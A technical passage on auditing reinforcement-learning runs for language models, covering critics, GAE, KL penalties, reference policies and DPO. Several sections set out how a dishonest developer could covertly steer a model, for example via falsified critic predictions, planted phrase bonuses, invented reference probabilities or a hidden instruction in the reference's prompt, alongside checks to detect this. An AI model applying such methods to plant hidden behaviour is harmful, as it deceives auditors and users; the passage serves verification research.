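$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - b(s,a))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] + \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[b(s,a)\right]$$

If the policy picks each answer half the time and one weight sets the log-odds between them, the true gradient is 0.25. The baselines of 2 and −1 make the first term −0.5, and the correction term adds 0.75, bringing the total back to 0.25.

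Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, read the code for several methods that use action-dependent baselines with this correction, which were meant to make training less noisy. They found that the code departed from the papers describing the methods. The code for one method, Q-Prop, rescaled the advantages but not the correction term, which biased the gradient. With this error fixed, Q-Prop did no better on simulated robots than the older method it had appeared to beat. The code for another method fitted the baseline to the current batch before using it on that batch, which also biased the gradient. This bias helped on one simulated robot and made training unstable on another. An auditor who had only the published descriptions would have expected unbiased updates in both cases.

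A critic fitted to the current batch can learn the outcomes it is supposed to predict. Tucker and colleagues point out that a powerful enough network could memorise the batch and reduce the learning signal to zero. The developer should therefore commit to the critic's weights before the policy generates the rollouts that the critic will score.

The timing of the commitment matters most when each prompt gets only one rollout, because an auditor then has no other rollout of that prompt to compare. When a prompt has several rollouts, the critic's input before the first token is the same for each, so its recorded values there must agree. An auditor could detect some baselines chosen separately for each rollout by checking that these values match.

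*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a large training run with a critic. T1 is a Tencent model with 122 billion weights that works in a computer terminal, and its critic is a second network of the same size. At each step the critic trains before the policy, but the policy's advantages use the critic's values from before its own update, which is the order an auditor would want.

Under T1's schedule, the policy generates rollouts for the next step while the current update is still running. The critic that will score them isn't finished when the first ones begin, so the developer can't yet commit to its weights. The developer can instead commit to everything that determines those weights: the previous critic, its optimiser state, the batch it is about to learn from and the update rule.

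*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SAO, a method in which the policy may change several times while generating one rollout. For such a run, the specification could require that a critic score a rollout before training on it, and the transcript would list which rollouts went into each critic update.

### Generalised advantage estimation

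Because a critic makes a prediction at every token, it can also help decide which tokens deserve credit. PPO usually does this with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues analysed. Write $V(s_t)$ for the critic's prediction before token $t$ and $r_t$ for the reward after it. For most language-model runs, $r_t$ is zero until the last token. The advantage is

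$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. It is usually 1 for language models, and we assume that below. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantage depends on the critic's later predictions. At $\lambda = 1$ those predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage is only the change in the critic's prediction from one token to the next.

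Consider a three-token rollout with a final reward of 1, and suppose the critic's second prediction rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

| Critic's predictions | Advantages at λ = 1 | Advantages at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4, −0.1, 0.2 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the change affects only the second token. At $\lambda = 0$ it also raises the first token's advantage from 0.1 to 0.4. The critic makes its second prediction after reading the first token, so an error in it rewards the policy for choosing that token. In effect, the baseline depends on the action, with no correction term. This is why Schulman and colleagues find that GAE is unbiased for any critic at $\lambda = 1$, but biased at lower values unless the critic is accurate.

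A developer could exploit this even with a critic committed on time. Suppose the critic overrates any text that contains a hidden phrase by an amount $e$, from the moment the phrase appears until the end of the response. If $n$ more tokens follow, the advantage of the token that completes the phrase rises by

$$e\,(1 - \lambda^{n})$$

This is zero at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a common setting, and $n = 100$, it is 99.4% of $e$. The policy would then learn to write the phrase even though the checker gives no reward for it.

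The same arithmetic limits how much the final reward counts. Its weight in the advantage of a token $n$ places before the end is $\lambda^n$. *VAPO* (2025), a ByteDance paper on training reasoning models with critics, notes that $0.95^{100}$ is about 0.006, so the reward barely enters the advantages of early tokens. Its remedy is to let $\lambda$ grow with the response length $l$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

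Published runs use very different values of $\alpha$. For a 10,000-token response, the final reward would have the following direct weights in the first token's advantage.

| Setting | λ at 10,000 tokens | Weight of the final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ = 0.95 | 0.95 | Effectively zero |
| *VAPO*, α = 0.05 | 0.998 | About 2 in a billion |
| SAO, α = 1.5 | 0.99993 | 0.51 |
| T1, λ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

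In a run with *VAPO*'s settings, rewards affect the first tokens of a long response almost entirely through what the critic has learned from earlier rewards. An auditor could therefore confirm every reward and still know little about why training made those tokens more or less likely.

#### One free number per token

Falsifying a final reward gives the developer one free number per rollout. Falsifying the critic's predictions gives one per token, which for 1,024 rollouts of 10,000 tokens is about ten million. The developer can pick any advantages they like and work backwards from the last token to find predictions that produce them:

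$$V(s_t) = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) + \gamma\lambda \hat{A}_{t+1} - \hat{A}_t$$

This works for any $\lambda$, even when every reward is computed honestly. It is also more precise than a false reward, because the developer can reinforce one phrase in the middle of a response and leave the rest alone. If the transcript contains the predictions but not the critic that made them, the auditor can't rule this out.

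### Which changes to the reward preserve the best policy

An older result helps to explain when a critic acts as a hidden reward. Developers sometimes add small bonuses for intermediate progress, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. Besides multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, a developer can safely add

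$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, where the potential $\Phi$ is any function of the state. With $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of zero at the end, the bonuses over a whole response add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the prompt. Every response to that prompt gets the same total, so the ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus can change the best policy unless one knows more about the task.

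For example, a bonus of 0.1 each time the policy writes "let me check" would teach it to repeat the phrase. A potential-based version would have to subtract the bonuses again before the response ends. An auditor can test for this by adding up the bonuses in each stored rollout and comparing the total with $-\Phi(s_0)$.

Schulman and colleagues show that GAE is a form of reward shaping, with the critic as the potential. Each $\delta_t$ is a shaped reward, and GAE sums these rewards with an extra discount $\lambda$. When $\lambda = 1$, the critic's contributions cancel except for the baseline. When $\lambda < 1$, later contributions count for less and no longer cancel. The critic in effect becomes part of the reward, so the developer must provide the same evidence for it as for any other scorer.

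Ng and colleagues' guarantee applies only to the best possible policy, which a run of a few hundred steps may never reach. Potential-based bonuses can still change what the policy learns during such a run, so they belong in the committed specification too.

Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that store a predicted return for each action, adding potential-based bonuses to the reward has the same effect on every update as starting from different predictions. The proof doesn't cover PPO's critics, but it suggests that a developer who is free to choose a critic's initial weights has something close to a free choice of bonuses.

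### The critic as a second run

The remedy is to treat the critic's training as a run of its own, with its own transcript. It needs at least these items:

- the initial weights, with a record of how the developer produced them
- the optimiser state, which for Adam-type optimisers includes running averages of past gradients
- the update rule, including the target, the loss, the learning rate and the number of updates per step
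- the exact input that the critic read
- checkpoints, and a digest of the weights after every update.

The critic's initial weights also matter in practice. *VAPO* warms up its critic for 50 steps on responses from a fixed policy before the main run starts. The full method scored 60 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, but only 11 without the warm-up. For T1, Yang and colleagues did a whole reinforcement-learning run on about 14,600 other tasks as the warm-up and kept only the critic. An auditor tracing that critic to its origin would have to replay the training of the discarded policy.

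The optimiser state is easy to overlook because nobody needs it to use a model. T1's checkpoints contain only weights, saved every ten steps, so a run that crashes has to start again. An auditor who loaded a checkpoint couldn't reproduce the next update without the optimiser's running averages. The optimiser state takes 12 bytes per weight by Yang and colleagues' memory formula, or about 1.5 TB for each of T1's two networks. A developer could save it in full at a few points, publish digests at every step, and regenerate the states in between on request.

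Digests of every update aren't enough by themselves to prove how a model was trained. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a hash chain that covers each environment transition and optimiser update in two small environments, and replays the transitions exactly. According to the paper, however, this result does not certify the optimiser's state or the original training process.

Update rules also vary more than the name "PPO" suggests. Critics usually learn by minimising the squared error between their predictions and a target return, but *Start Classifying* (2026) treats the prediction as a classification problem. SAO updates its critic twice for each policy update and freezes the critic's attention layers. Its score on AIME 2025 fell from 97.3% to 95.0% with one critic update instead of two, and to 90.6% without the frozen layers. SAO computes $\delta_t$ from the end of one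 action to the start of the next, skipping text from tools, so an auditor who used the ordinary formula would get different advantages.

A written description of training may leave a hyperparameter's value unclear. Yang and colleagues say in their introduction that the learning rate of T1's critic is 30 times the policy's, but the two rates they list, 0.000015 and 0.000001, differ by a factor of 15. The commitment should therefore cover the configuration file.

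The critic's input needs a digest because a critic may read things that the policy can't. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, gave their critics the reference answer and a solution to each mathematics problem. The extra information adds no bias if it is independent of the policy's next token, given the text so far. A solution written before the run meets that condition, but a summary of how the rollout ended doesn't, and would let the critic adjust its baseline to the outcome.

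With these records, the auditor can check a step as follows:

1. Load the critic's weights from before the step, run it on the recorded rollouts, and compare its predictions with the recorded ones, within a tolerance.
2. Compute the advantages from the recorded rewards and predictions, and replay the policy's update.
3. Compute the critic's targets from the same rewards, replay the critic's update, and compare the new weights with the next digest.

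The third check limits how long a planted error can last. Correctly computed updates pull the critic towards the rewards that the policy earns, so a critic that starts out overrating a phrase should gradually stop doing so, at a speed that depends on the learning rate and on how often the phrase appears. But when the critic is as large as the policy, as in T1, replaying both updates takes roughly twice as much computation as replaying the policy update alone.

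Explained variance, a cheaper statistic, gives weaker evidence. It is the share of the variation in returns $R$ that the critic predicts:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

A perfect critic scores 1, and a negative value means that subtracting the critic's predictions adds noise. T1's critic settled between 0.71 and 0.86. Predictions that a developer invented to steer the policy might score badly, but a genuine critic can too. In an earlier run, Yang and colleagues' critic had no warm-up, started at −33.6 and stayed negative for 30 of 58 logged steps. A planted bonus for a rare phrase, however, would hardly lower the score.

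### Group baselines

GRPO avoids all this by using the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. The cleanest version is the leave-one-out baseline, which averages the rewards of every response in the group except the one in question:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

Because the policy writes the responses independently, this baseline doesn't depend on response $i$. GRPO's group average does, since it includes $r_i$, but the difference is only a constant factor:

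$$r_i - \text{mean}(r) = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

For rewards of (1, 0, 0, 0), leave-one-out gives advantages of (1, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33), and subtracting the average gives three quarters of each value. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it changes how much each group counts. Wei and colleagues explain that a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division for this reason.

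In each case, an auditor who has the rewards can recompute the baseline with a few additions, without replaying a second network that has its own warm-up and optimiser state.

The auditor needs every member of the group. If two of the three wrong responses go missing, the average rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Members can go missing for innocent reasons, because waiting for long rollouts holds up the whole step. T1 launches 560 rollouts per step, keeps the first 512 to finish and cancels the rest. Replay can't show which finished first, since that depends on how fast the machines were running that day. Cancelling a rollout changes the baseline for every other member of its group, whereas with a critic it doesn't affect the other baselines. A developer using groups could commit to their membership in advance and discard any incomplete group.

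A running average of past rewards is nearly as easy to audit and works with one rollout per prompt. If the average excludes the current reward, earlier commitments already determine it. Hou and colleagues tried averaging the last eight rewards for each prompt. Training with this baseline scored 79.8% on AIME 2025, against 97.3% for SAO with its critic, so the simpler audit would have meant a score 17.5 points lower.

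### Which runs have a critic

After DeepSeek-R1, most open projects dropped critics, but several large runs have used them again. *VAPO* trained a 32-billion-weight model that scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, compared with 50 for DAPO, which has no critic. Hou and colleagues report that SAO is part of the pipeline that trained GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion weights, to act as an agent.

Yang and colleagues tried GRPO before choosing PPO for T1. The model trained with GRPO resolved 51.7% of tasks on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark at both steps they tested, 10 and 20, while the one trained with PPO reached 64.0% by step 110. The comparison is weak because the PPO run was longer, but their reasons for choosing PPO apply to other long tasks. In many GRPO groups every attempt fails, so the policy learns nothing from them, and each group has to wait for its slowest attempt to finish.

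Wei and colleagues compared the two methods across more than 1,200 runs. They model how closely a batch of $B$ rollouts points in the direction of the true gradient, on a scale where 1 is perfect, as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where $\nu$ measures noise and $c$ is the limit for very large batches. A critic lowers the noise, but its bias can lower the limit too. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$, and GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 10{,}000$. PPO is then ahead at $B = 1{,}000$, by 0.57 to 0.30, and GRPO overtakes it at 15,000.

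Their experiments followed this pattern. In mathematics, GRPO matched PPO at a batch size of 256 when PPO relied only lightly on its critic, and overtook PPO at about 1,000 when PPO relied on it heavily. With terminal agents, GRPO matched PPO only at 2,048, the largest batch size they tried. Critics are therefore most useful when rollouts are long and compute-intensive and batches are small. An auditor of a large agent run should expect to find a critic, and so to replay two networks.

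## Committing to the reference policy and the KL penalty

Many runs load another network, the reference policy, to compute the KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from settling on a few high-scoring answers. Nobody trains the reference during the run, but its probabilities can affect every update.

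### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$, the usual objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference. To find the best policy, define

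$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

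### A reference for any policy and any reward

The same formula works backwards. Given a final policy $\pi$ and a declared reward $r$, the reference that makes them consistent is

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a model that chooses between two answers ends training with probabilities (0.9, 0.1), and the developer declares rewards of (0, 1) and $\beta = 1$. The reference policy must then be proportional to $(0.9,\ 0.1e^{-1})$, which normalizes to about (0.96, 0.04). With that reference, a reward for the second answer appears to explain a model that gives the first answer 90% of the time.

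If the policy also started at (0.96, 0.04), the explanation is fair, because the reward raised the second answer from 4% to 10% and the preference for the first came from earlier training. But the formula doesn't require the policy to start at the reference. A policy that starts at (0.5, 0.5) has the same optimum, so training raises the probability of the first answer from 50% to 90%, even though every reward in the transcript favours the second and each step replays correctly.

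An auditor can therefore infer the reward from the final policy only by comparing that policy with the reference. With a reference of (0.5, 0.5), the policy (0.9, 0.1) would imply a reward that favours the first answer by 2.2, but with a reference of (0.96, 0.04), it implies one that favours the second by 1.

This argument describes only the optimum, and a real run may stop far short of it. It also doesn't carry over exactly to GRPO. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that GRPO's treatment of rewards and its penalty both differ from the standard objective's.

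The developer also has to build a reference network that gives suitable probabilities on every prompt that matters. A smaller $\beta$ makes the required probabilities more extreme. At $\beta = 0.1$, the reference in the example would have to give the second answer a probability of about five in a million. Long responses make this easier because the required factor is spread over many tokens. At $\beta = 0.001$, a reward gap of 1 requires a factor of $e^{1000}$, but over 10,000 tokens that is only about 10% per token. Finally, a reference made for this purpose would have no legitimate training history, so the developer couldn't link it to an earlier checkpoint that an auditor had already accepted.

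### Copying a model through the penalty

A dishonest developer can transfer another model's behaviour without solving for a reference, by loading that model as the reference. If every reward is zero, the objective is just $-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the best policy is an exact copy of the reference.

Developers already do this openly, under the name on-policy distillation. A "student" model writes responses, and a "teacher" model scores every token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, sets each token's advantage to

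$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The company notes that this can be a one-line change to reinforcement-learning code that already has a KL penalty, because the developer only has to swap the model in the penalty.

On-policy distillation is fast. Thinking Machines Lab quotes figures from the technical report for Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Starting from a similar model, reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours to reach 67.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU hours to reach 74.4%. In Thinking Machines Lab's own replication, distillation raised a model with 8 billion weights from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps.

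Two further experiments in the same post matter more for an audit. In the first, the company trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result back into the original model, which matched its teacher in under 10 steps. In the second, the student trained on a single mathematics prompt, a limit involving cube roots, for 20 steps of 256 rollouts each and came close to the teacher's AIME score. An auditor therefore can't rule out copying by checking that the prompts look harmless or that the reference was present only briefly.

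Developers now routinely use the method to train large models. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have adopted it. Open training libraries also support it. Tang (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning with SkyRL*, describes it as quick and simple to add, and Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* covers teachers with around 100 billion weights. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the method works only if the teacher and student have compatible ways of reasoning and the teacher has abilities that the student's training hasn't already covered.

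#### One update, two descriptions

The boundary between a reward and a reference is partly a matter of bookkeeping. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that for any third model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$,

$$-\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

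The left side is distillation, and the right side is reinforcement learning with $\beta = 1$ and a reward equal to the log-ratio of two models. The third model cancels out, so it can be any model that gives every response some probability, a condition that *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) specifies. A developer could describe the same run as copying a teacher or as maximising a learned reward with an approved reference.

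The third model, the reference, no longer cancels out when the developer multiplies the reward by a factor $\lambda$ other than 1. The optimal policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{teacher}}^{\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\lambda}$. With a teacher of (0.9, 0.1) and $\lambda = 2$, the first answer has a probability of 0.99 if the reference is (0.5, 0.5), but 0.77 if it is (0.96, 0.04). Yang, Liu and colleagues used factors above 1 to merge several specialist models into one student that outperformed each of them in its own field. When the teacher was larger than the student, they got better results by using the teacher's earlier version as the reference. The developer of such a run has to commit to both the teacher and the reference, because the result depends on both.

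*$D^2$-OPD* (2026) describes a variant that uses one more model. It computes the reward from how training changed the teacher, which requires the teacher's weights from before and after that training. It measures the KL penalty against a separate starting policy.

#### When the rewards cancel

A declared reward doesn't prevent copying from the reference policy if the reward has no effect on training. When all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, GRPO sets every advantage to zero, but a KL penalty in the loss still pulls the policy towards the reference. A developer can therefore turn the run into distillation from the reference by picking prompts that the policy always solves or never solves, even though the checker's scores are all correct. A small penalty coefficient gives little protection, because Adam-type optimisers divide each gradient by its recent size. If the penalty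 supplies the only gradient, the steps are about as large with $\beta = 0.001$ as with $\beta = 1$.

A regulator who counts training compute would also miss the compute used to train a hidden teacher. The student's transcript could be accurate in every other respect and still leave out the run that produced most of the student's abilities.

### What the developer must fix

The developer should commit to the following before the run:

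- the reference's weights, with a link to an earlier checkpoint whose training the developer has already proved
- the exact input that the reference reads, including any system prompt, and the temperature applied to its probabilities
- the coefficient $\beta$ and any rule for changing it
- the formula that estimates the KL divergence
- whether the penalty enters the reward or the loss
- the steps at which the reference will change, and what will replace it.

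The proof must also commit to the reference policy's input. Yang, Liu and colleagues mention research on self-distillation, in which a model learns to behave as if its prompt contained some extra text. The teacher can have the same weights as the student and differ only in its prompt. A developer could therefore load the approved reference, with the correct digest, and add a hidden instruction to its prompt. The policy would then learn to follow the instruction even though its own prompt doesn't contain it.

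A simple rule would prevent most of this. The reference must be the policy's starting weights or an earlier version of the policy from the same run, and it must read the same input as the policy. Any other model counts as a teacher and needs its own transcript. The auditor can test the rule with little computation at the first step. If the reference is the starting policy, both give the same probability to every token, so the recorded penalty should be zero apart from rounding.

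### Three estimators of the same penalty

An exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible response, so developers estimate it from the tokens that the policy wrote. Let $u$ be the reference's probability for a token divided by the policy's. Three formulas are common, all from a 2020 note by John Schulman, and *MDPO* (2025) sets them out as

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

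The first estimator is correct on average but noisy, and it is negative whenever the reference assigns a token a higher probability than the policy does. The second and third are never negative, but only the third is correct on average. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) points out that on-policy distillation uses the first with its sign reversed.

An estimate of the KL penalty can have the right average value and still give the wrong update. A developer can put the estimate in the reward or in the loss. If it goes in the reward, the code subtracts it as a fixed number, so it multiplies the token's gradient like any other reward. If it goes in the loss, the code differentiates the estimate's formula but leaves out how changing the weights changes which tokens the policy samples.

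For example, if the policy gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the reference gives them 0.25 and 0.75, the true KL divergence is 0.144. Its gradient with respect to the policy's log-odds for the first token is 0.275.

| Estimator | Average value | Average gradient, in the reward | Average gradient, in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.144 | 0.275 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.161 | 0.040 | 0.275 |
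| $k_3$ | 0.144 | 0.025 | 0.250 |

Putting $k_1$ in the loss only adds noise, because the penalty then has no effect on average. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that $k_2$ in the loss gives the right gradient, although it gives the wrong value for the divergence. Putting $k_3$ in the loss gives the gradient of the divergence with the two models in reverse order.

With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty can push the policy away from the reference. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the reference gives it 0.2, the policy should raise that probability. But the penalty is 0.307 on that token and 0.007 on the alternative, so training lowers the token's probability further.

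Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four of these combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With $k_3$ in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every coefficient they tried, from 0.05 to 1. With $k_1$ in the loss, training was unstable at several coefficients. The other two combinations were stable, and $k_1$ in the reward gave better models than $k_3$ in the loss. For Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which were outside the training topic.

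Their advice to prefer $k_1$ in the reward may not suit every kind of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which is about models that don't generate their tokens in order, reports stable training only with $k_2$. An auditor has to know which one the developer used, but doesn't have to settle which is best. Shah and colleagues show that in some training libraries, one or two configuration flags determine which is used.

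#### Placement and normalisation

The placement of the KL penalty also matters under GRPO. With $k_1$ in the reward, normalisation magnifies a tiny KL penalty, as it does a tiny length penalty. If four correct responses differ only in their penalties, multiplying the coefficient by ten leaves their advantages unchanged. GRPO doesn't normalise a penalty placed in the loss, so the coefficient still sets the penalty's weight there.

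The specification must also state whether the formula applies to each token or to the whole response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) writes $k_3$ using the probability of the whole response, while Shah and colleagues describe GRPO's penalty as a sum over tokens. The two can differ widely. For a response of 10,000 tokens, if the reference policy gives each token 99% of the probability that the trained policy does, the whole-response formula gives 99.5 and the sum over tokens gives 0.5. With $k_1$ the two would be equal, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

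Some developers compare the models on several likely tokens at each position instead of only the sampled one. They must then choose which model's likely tokens to use. Hugging Face explains that forward KL uses the teacher's top tokens and reverse KL uses the student's, and that the two give different results for the same models and text. The commitment should include the number of tokens and the model that selects them.

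### Replacing the reference

A fixed reference can hold back a long run. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that after a few hundred steps, the accumulated penalty starts to dominate the objective and progress stalls. This problem led to ProRL, a method for prolonged training that keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy. ProRL resets the optimiser's state at the same time, so an auditor who replaced only the reference would compute a different next update.

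*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version without human demonstrations, with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so it used 26 different references. Peigné and colleagues' plan for reinforcement learning assumes a frozen reference, so it would need a small extension to cover a run like this.

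Replacement weakens the penalty more than the coefficient suggests. If training reached its optimum in each period, the policy after $n$ periods would be

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{n\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

which is the optimum for a fixed reference and a coefficient of $\beta/n$. Starting from (0.96, 0.04) with rewards of (0, 1) and $\beta = 1$, the second answer's probability would be 0.10 after one period and 0.86 after five. Real runs don't converge in each period, but a developer who can decide on replacements during the run has a way to loosen the penalty without touching the declared coefficient.

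An honest replacement of the reference policy is easy to audit because the new reference is a policy checkpoint already in the transcript. The developer gives the checkpoint's step number, and the auditor checks that its digest matches that of the new reference. The KL penalty should be zero immediately after the replacement, as it is at the start of the run. Fixing the replacement schedule in advance also prevents a developer from using a different model as the reference for a few steps, which could be long enough for the policy to copy much of that model's behaviour.

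*EMA Policy Gradient* uses a moving average of the policy's weights as the reference, so an auditor can't match it to any single checkpoint. The auditor would need the averaging rule and either a digest of the average at each step or the policy's weights from every step since the developer last committed to the average.

### Runs without a penalty

Other developers have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started, so the penalty isn't necessary. The paper doesn't measure how much removing it contributed to the model's results. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long outputs, also removes the penalty.

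Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty helped in some settings but not in others. A Qwen3 model trained to predict the inputs and outputs of code did best with no penalty. But when the policy was several updates ahead of the model that generated the rollouts, training without a penalty became unstable, and adding one as either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss stabilized it.

A run without a KL penalty is simpler to audit because there is no reference policy to load. If the developer secretly used one, a replay with a KL coefficient of zero wouldn't reproduce the recorded weights, provided the penalty's effect is larger than the replay tolerance. The policy's starting weights still need their own proof, since they may already encode whatever the policy would have learned from a hidden reference.

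### Recomputing the penalty from stored tokens

The auditor doesn't have to generate any text to check a penalty based on sampled tokens. For a chosen step, the procedure is:

1. Find which reference applied at that step, and check its digest against the checkpoint that the schedule names.
2. Run the reference once over the prompt and the recorded response, and read off the log-probability of each recorded token.
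3. Do the same with the policy. If the penalty is in the reward, use the weights that wrote the rollout. If it is in the loss, use the weights at the gradient step in question.
4. Compare the log-probabilities with the recorded ones, within a tolerance like the one for a reward model.
5. Apply the committed formula and coefficient, leave out any text that came from tools, and replay the update.

The reference policy's log-probabilities for a response stay the same until the reference is replaced, so one pass serves several gradient steps. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, with one update per batch. An auditor replaying all 16 updates would run the reference once on each response, but would need the policy's current log-probabilities at every update.

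The auditor should compare log-probabilities, not penalties, because the penalty formulas magnify rounding errors differently. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.1, then $u = 100$. An error of 0.01 in the reference's log-probability changes $k_1$ by 0.01 but changes $k_3$ by about 1. When the models nearly agree, $k_3$ is less sensitive than $k_1$.

Recorded log-probabilities without the reference's weights are weak evidence. With $k_1$ in the reward, a developer who wants to add $a$ to a token's reward can report

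$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) = \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \frac{a}{\beta}$$

A developer who can invent the reference policy's probabilities gets one free number per token, as with invented critic predictions. They can subtract any amount from a token's reward, but the amount they can add is limited because no probability can exceed 1. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5, the largest possible bonus is $0.69\beta$.

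If the penalty compares 100 candidate tokens at each position, the reference's log-probabilities for the million-rollout run described earlier would take up 4 TB instead of 40 GB. The developer then has more reason to store only digests.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model and without generating rollouts during training. It still depends on a reference. Rafailov and colleagues start from the optimum above and solve it for the reward:

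$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

They then use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, this leaves the loss

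$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\right), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In DPO, the policy and the reference together act as the reward model, so changing the reference changes the policy that the same labels produce. If 73% of people prefer the second of two answers, the Bradley–Terry model implies a reward gap of 1. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference that gives the two answers probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), DPO's optimum is (0.27, 0.73), which matches the labels. With a reference of (0.96, 0.04), the same labels lead to (0.9, 0.1).

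The gradient shows how this happens. Every label makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, but the reference affects how much each label counts. The weight on a label is

$$\sigma\left(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\right)$$

If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, every label begins with a weight of 0.5. If the policy starts at (0.5, 0.5) and the reference is (0.96, 0.04), labels that favour the first answer begin with a weight of 0.96 and those that favour the second with 0.04, so the 27% minority that favours the first answer outweighs the majority. A false reference can't reverse a unanimous set of labels in this way, but it can reduce their weight to almost zero.

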